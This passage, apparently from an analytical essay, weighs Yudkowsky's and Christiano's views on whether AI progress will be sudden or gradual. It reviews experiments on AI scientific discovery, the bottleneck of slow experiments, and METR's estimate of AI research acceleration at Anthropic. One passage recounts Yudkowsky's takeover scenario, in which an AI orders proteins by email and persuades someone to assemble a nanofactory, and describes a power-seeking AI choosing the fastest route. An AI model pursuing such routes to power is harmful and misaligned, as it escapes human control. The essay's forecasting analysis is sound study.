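At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?") (Zhang, 2026) summarises a *Nature* article about several attempts of this kind.

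Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on data from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment in which a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

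Nick Levine, Alec Radford and David Duvenaud led a larger project, Talkie-1930. According to Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?*, the model has 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained only on English texts published before 1931. Relativity was already famous by then, so despite the article's title, the model can only be a test of later ideas. The team had trouble even with these, because some of the sources carried wrong dates or had picked up later material during digitisation. Zhang reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

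A third experiment used simulated planetary systems instead of old texts. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave an AI model data from a set of these systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws, to see if it would find the law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it came up with a different wrong law for each system. It missed a simple rule despite having data from many systems, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky expects from a superintelligence.

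Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that such failures come from the structure of today's language models. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws consequences from premises, induction generalises from many cases, and abduction invents a new explanation. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, so he must have made an abductive "jump". Language models, he argues, have no mechanism for one. He grants that a modern model could plausibly have done the deductive work if given Einstein's assumptions.

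The historical half of this argument supports Yudkowsky. If Einstein found general relativity with so little data, scarce data cannot be an absolute barrier to deep theories, although he could build on Newton's mechanics and special relativity, which is much more than three frames of an apple. The half about language models is harder to establish. Hla's result fits it, but fits equally well with Machina Mirabilis being a weak model. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan, despite the orbit experiment, described this as real conceptual progress. He thought the AI had introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force.

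The failures of small models are generally weak evidence about what stronger ones can do. There is too little text from before 1900 to train a model on it at the scale of today's leading systems. A model that barely understands the physics in its training data will not invent quantum mechanics, whether or not a larger model could. Similarly, small language models could not have resolved the open mathematical problems that larger ones resolved in 2026. A more informative test would compare a historical model with one of the same size trained on modern text, as Levine's team did with Talkie-1930 on other tasks. If the modern model also fails to invent theories that were not in its training data, the historical model's failure is more likely due to a lack of size or skill than to the absence of modern text.

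A success would also be hard to interpret, because some later physics might have leaked into the training data. Hla had also already picked out the puzzles that turned out to matter, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out which anomalies deserved attention.

### Invented worlds

Leaks are less of a problem if the laws the AI has to discover are fictitious. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, tried this in June 2026. According to ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built an AI scientist called Albert. Albert is a loop of language-model agents in which one proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses what to test next, and a third operates the simulated instruments.

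ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, and between three and six instruments. The AI system Albert could experiment for up to 24 hours before submitting its theory. It found all five rules of the chemistry world when it used GPT-5.5 as its language model, and two when it used Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, it found every relationship with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. In each of the other three worlds, it found at most three of the five rules with either model. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

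ARIA scored the models generously, counting only the best of each model's three runs in each world and not penalising wrong rules, though partly correct rules earned nothing. Even so, the results count against the idea that language models can only recall or slightly rework what they have read, since the models had to find these rules by experiment. Outsiders can't easily judge how far the rules departed from familiar science, because ARIA keeps them secret to keep them out of training data.

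The five worlds are less useful as a test of learning from little evidence. ARIA scored the rules found and the minutes spent, but not the number of experiments, so a model that needed ten experiments to find a rule would score no better than one that needed a thousand.

In a separate benchmark, Albert had to mix 40 base compounds, which interacted in unexpected ways, into the best possible material. Every experiment reduced its score, so it had to decide when another test was no longer worthwhile. ARIA ran 50 attempts with each model and set-up. Letting Albert write its own optimisation programs, or keep notes on good strategies from earlier attempts, brought surprisingly little automatic benefit. The code sometimes helped, but sometimes Albert got stuck in long rounds of debugging.

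## Would slow experiments make progress gradual?

ARIA's AI scientist ran its experiments in software, but cells take days to grow and a drug trial can last years, however fast the AI runs. The time experiments take limits progress, and this experiment bottleneck is one reason to doubt the last of Yudkowsky's claims, that events won't by default unfold slowly enough for people to react. Another is gradualism, the view that AI abilities will grow continuously, so that weaker but useful systems arrive before overpowering ones. Christiano, the best-known gradualist in this debate, argues mainly from how technologies have developed in the past, and slow experiments play little part in his case.

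### What Christiano disputes

Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" in June 2022 with a list of agreements and disagreements. He accepts much of the essay's first item. He expects AI to become far more capable than people, and thinks there is probably no strong technical hurdle near human level. He also thinks AI's share of intellectual work could grow from very small to a large majority within a few years. He does not make Pope's objection that Go has an exact score and research doesn't.

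Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about the speed and route of AI progress. Yudkowsky often describes a single AI that builds nanotechnology and defeats humanity in one step. Christiano replies that weaker AIs will exist before any system can do that, and that they will already have transformed research or caused a disaster by more mundane means. He also denies that "smart enough to improve itself" marks a threshold. He expects AIs to do AI research much as people do and to get better at it gradually.

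In item 11 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that an AI would have to generalise from its training to build nanotechnology, because a million failed attempts would be too expensive. Christiano instead expects developers to train AIs on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, with many people involved at first and fewer later. Each part of such a project would resemble something the AI had practised. Somebody would still have to judge whether the whole project was going well. Feedback on those judgements is slow, and models' poor scores on research proposals suggest that people may have to do this part for longest.

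Gradual does not have to mean slow. Christiano has modelled AI progress with a curve that never jumps:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2, \qquad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - x_0 t}$$

Here $x$ is the level of AI capability and $x_0$ is its starting value. Growth speeds up as $x$ rises, because better AI does more to improve AI. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at $t = 1/x_0$. No real quantity becomes infinite, but the curve is smooth up to that point. In 2021 Christiano sketched a scenario, which he thought rather unlikely, in which AI output doubled once a year until AI took over the research. The next doubling would take six months and the one after that three, so all the doublings after the takeover would fit into a year. Even if he is right about gradualism, people might have little time to react at the end, though they would have had years of weaker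 systems as a warning.

One reply is that progress could speed up sharply even if each approach to AI research improves smoothly. An AI designed specifically for self-improvement might start out worse than ordinary AI-assisted research and then overtake it. Capability would not jump at that point, but it could begin to grow much faster.

### How far ahead of the trend was AlphaZero?

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about these questions in a long online chat that also included the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Yudkowsky treated DeepMind's Go programs as a sign that AI progress comes in jumps, so Christiano tried to measure the jump.

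By his reckoning, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's best program stood about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At the old rate that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware the program used while playing, and something more because self-play exaggerates rating gaps between strong programs. His final best guess was ten years. He had begun the conversation at five or six, and he admitted that ten was "just a lot bigger than 5". (He called the program AlphaZero, but the chart he was reading comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper.)

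Christiano attributed this to how little anyone had invested in computer Go, which meant that a rich laboratory entering the field could make years of progress at once. Translation and image recognition had attracted far more effort, and progress there, as he saw it, had been slow and without big jumps. He expected AI research to progress in the same way because many companies would be spending heavily on it. But he conceded that if AI improving AI were like AlphaZero, "it would happen extremely fast".

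Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure of Go strength in hindsight to make the result look predictable. Christiano replied that the trend graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, which answers most of that objection. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody in the field had announced a year ahead that the professionals were about to lose. Skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. This is a fair reason to be wary of explanations made afterwards, but it doesn't favour either man's method, because Yudkowsky had not disagreed with the 20% at the time.

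His better answer was that nearly complete abilities may be worth very little. He said a car that can handle 99% of road situations is "economically almost worthless". This could turn smooth progress into a sudden effect. If a task has 500 steps and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. But this applies only to tasks where a single mistake ruins everything and nobody can catch it. Language models have found many paying users despite making plenty of mistakes, because a person or a test can often correct the output, which supports Christiano's view on this point.

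Cotra helped Christiano and Yudkowsky narrow their dispute. Both agreed that an AI able to improve itself to overwhelming power in two hours would come after one that needed two years, but they disagreed about how long after. Christiano tentatively guessed that the time needed might halve each year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at a steady rate the gap would be about 13 years, though AI's own contributions would shorten it. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be less than two years.

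Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from first becoming competent at a narrow task to beating the best humans at it. Christiano also expected this to take years instead of the decades it had taken in chess and Go, so the rapid successes since then do little to settle their argument.

Progress might not be gradual if developers could use self-play to generate unlimited high-quality practice in general reasoning, as they did for Go. Sudden jumps are otherwise unlikely, because different neural-network designs improve in similar ways as developers add computing power, and the supply of chips and money grows fairly steadily. With unlimited practice, abilities could rise without waiting for more hardware. Formal proofs are one candidate for such practice. Models trained mostly on ordinary text are already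 so capable that this kind of breakthrough might be enough to reach AGI.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the limited supply of good internet text as a reason for progress to slow in 2025. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score helped to keep up the pace. In that year, at least, generated practice seems to have sustained the existing trend more than it caused a sudden jump. The wave of mathematical results in 2026 looks more like a jump, but mathematical work can be scored exactly.

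### Four years of waiting

Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which researchers spend six thinking and four waiting for experiments. If an AI thinks $s$ times as fast, the project takes

$$T = \frac{6}{s} + 4 \ \text{years}$$

At ten times human thinking speed, the project would take 4.6 years, and at a thousand times, four years and about two days. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave four years of experiments, so faster thinking can speed up the whole project by at most two and a half times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

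Yudkowsky accepts that speeding up one part of research doesn't shorten the rest. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has a page titled *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car would shorten the travel, but the shopping would still take an hour.

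To get below four years, an AI has to change the experiments. Suppose the four years consist of eight six-month rounds, each planned from the results of the one before. Running a thousand tests at once makes a round more informative but doesn't bring the results sooner. If better planning cuts the eight rounds to three, the total time falls to 18 months. If a new instrument then gives results in one month instead of six, the total falls to three months. A simulation could eliminate rounds if somebody already knows the relevant laws well enough to compute what would happen. But to learn directly whether a drug does harm after two years of use, someone has to take it for two years.

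Forethought makes a related argument about shortages of training data. It expects them to slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, but not to stop the acceleration. If every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the last. But if every step includes a fixed wait, no step can be shorter than that wait, as the table shows for steps that would otherwise halve in length.

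| Months taken by | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Every step 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Four months of experiments in every step | 16 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 |

In the bottom row, no step can take less than four months. So whether experiments would keep progress gradual depends on whether the wait itself shrinks as AI improves.

### How few experiments could a superhuman mind manage with?

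Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better thinker would greatly reduce the delay from slow experiments. It could notice that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or combine many tests in one and work out the separate results by reasoning. It could also build faster apparatus. For example, instead of ordering a hundred drugs from a laboratory, it might order one bacterium with the genes to make all of them. Or it could skip the test and design something that works whichever guess is right. They cite the GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't.

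Their historical examples are less impressive than the list. The Human Genome Project took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, a saving of 13%. But researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, so they were working at least five times as fast as in the previous eleven. This shows that better methods can greatly speed up a measurement that people already know how to make. It is weaker evidence about experiments where the delay comes from the thing being studied, such as a tumour or an ageing animal.

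General relativity is a better example for them. They say the theory went eight years without a test on new data, but that this delayed no real progress because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The eight years must run from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the sun bends starlight and got half the right answer. He corrected the figure in 1915 by improving the theory, four years before the eclipse photographs confirmed it. Thought did replace an experiment here, but Einstein had a simple theory to find and a century of careful astronomy to check it against. Biologists usually have neither when they want to know what an unfamiliar protein does in a living cell.

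*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, a short question-and-answer page, adds an argument that matters more for Yudkowsky's purposes. An AI that can work out theory quickly could survey many possible technologies and pursue whichever needs the fewest experiments, even one humans would never have chosen. This would help an AI that wanted power by any means, but not one told to cure a particular disease. People could be sure of having time to react only if every dangerous route were slow, so a single fast route is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, though he still has to show that one exists. The page acknowledges that the need for data may constrain how quickly AI can act. It says the constraint will probably be "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem", but gives no estimate.

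### Proteins and enzymes

Yudkowsky describes his own candidate for a fast route in the second item of "AGI Ruin", on MIRI's site. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble themselves into a tiny factory, which builds more advanced nanomachines. He says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers, but that this objection has been less common since AlphaFold 2.

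He is right about that objection. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, often about as accurately as a laboratory measurement, and it runs on ordinary hardware. But it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had already measured by experiment and collected in a public archive since 1971. Measuring a single structure could take months or years.

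AlphaFold 2 therefore supports the argument that existing data can hold more information than humans have extracted. It isn't evidence that an AI could design a working nanofactory in a few attempts, because there is no archive of nanofactories to learn from. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI would have to generalise from evolved proteins to machines that nobody has made, as his item 11 implies.

A more recent case shows the same division between searching and testing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its AI model Claude found a previously unknown enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026), about 950 Claude agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences, and researchers then confirmed the finding in the laboratory.

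In early October, two weeks after the announcement, the system's function was still unknown. Biologists had spent decades filling the databases, so the agents could search them without waiting for experiments, but no database recorded what these enzymes do. Anthropic has built its own laboratory to test such discoveries.

CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, gives some idea of how long a discovery like this can take to become a medicine. Biologists noticed its odd repeated DNA sequences in 1987 and turned it into an editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. Much of the early delay came from lack of interest. An AI that immediately followed up every odd repeat could remove that part of the delay, but it would still have to grow cells and wait to see how patients responded.

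### Where experiments run on computers

One would expect the bottleneck to be weakest in AI research, since its experiments run in data centres. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that optimists expect AI to automate this work first because a computer can check code and the experts are close at hand. Pope's worry about missing scores applies less to AI research than to most sciences.

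METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on how fast AI research and development is accelerating. METR evaluates AI systems and had access to some of Anthropic's internal data. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks studying performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

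The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that an extrapolation he himself calls naive puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. But we would see a doubled pace well before a bottleneck began to limit progress. The ten-year project with four years of waiting would also go twice as fast if thinking sped up sixfold, and after that even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only another 25% faster. Forethought describes a plausible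 limit of this kind for AI research. Some improvements to algorithms may help only in larger training runs, and if so, a shortage of computing power could stop progress from accelerating.

METR's finding fits Christiano's picture of how AI will come to improve itself, since systems that are far from overpowering are already speeding up AI research. It gives less support to the hope that gradual progress will be slow.

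On what would happen outside the data centre, Forethought points out that AlphaZero's learning algorithm carried over from chess to Go, though its trained networks did not. An AI that had become superhuman at AI research might therefore design an algorithm that learned practical jobs from as little data as people need. A thousand people in each job could wear cameras and record their screens, giving the AI about 300 years of experience per job to learn from within four months. Forethought guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

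AlphaZero is weak evidence for this, since its three games all had exact rules and an exact score. Forethought's other example, the spread of the transformer beyond text, is stronger, although transformers needed a great deal of data in each new field. The plan also covers only work people already do. An AI would learn from recordings of chemists how they run a trial, but the recordings would not contain the results of trials nobody has run.
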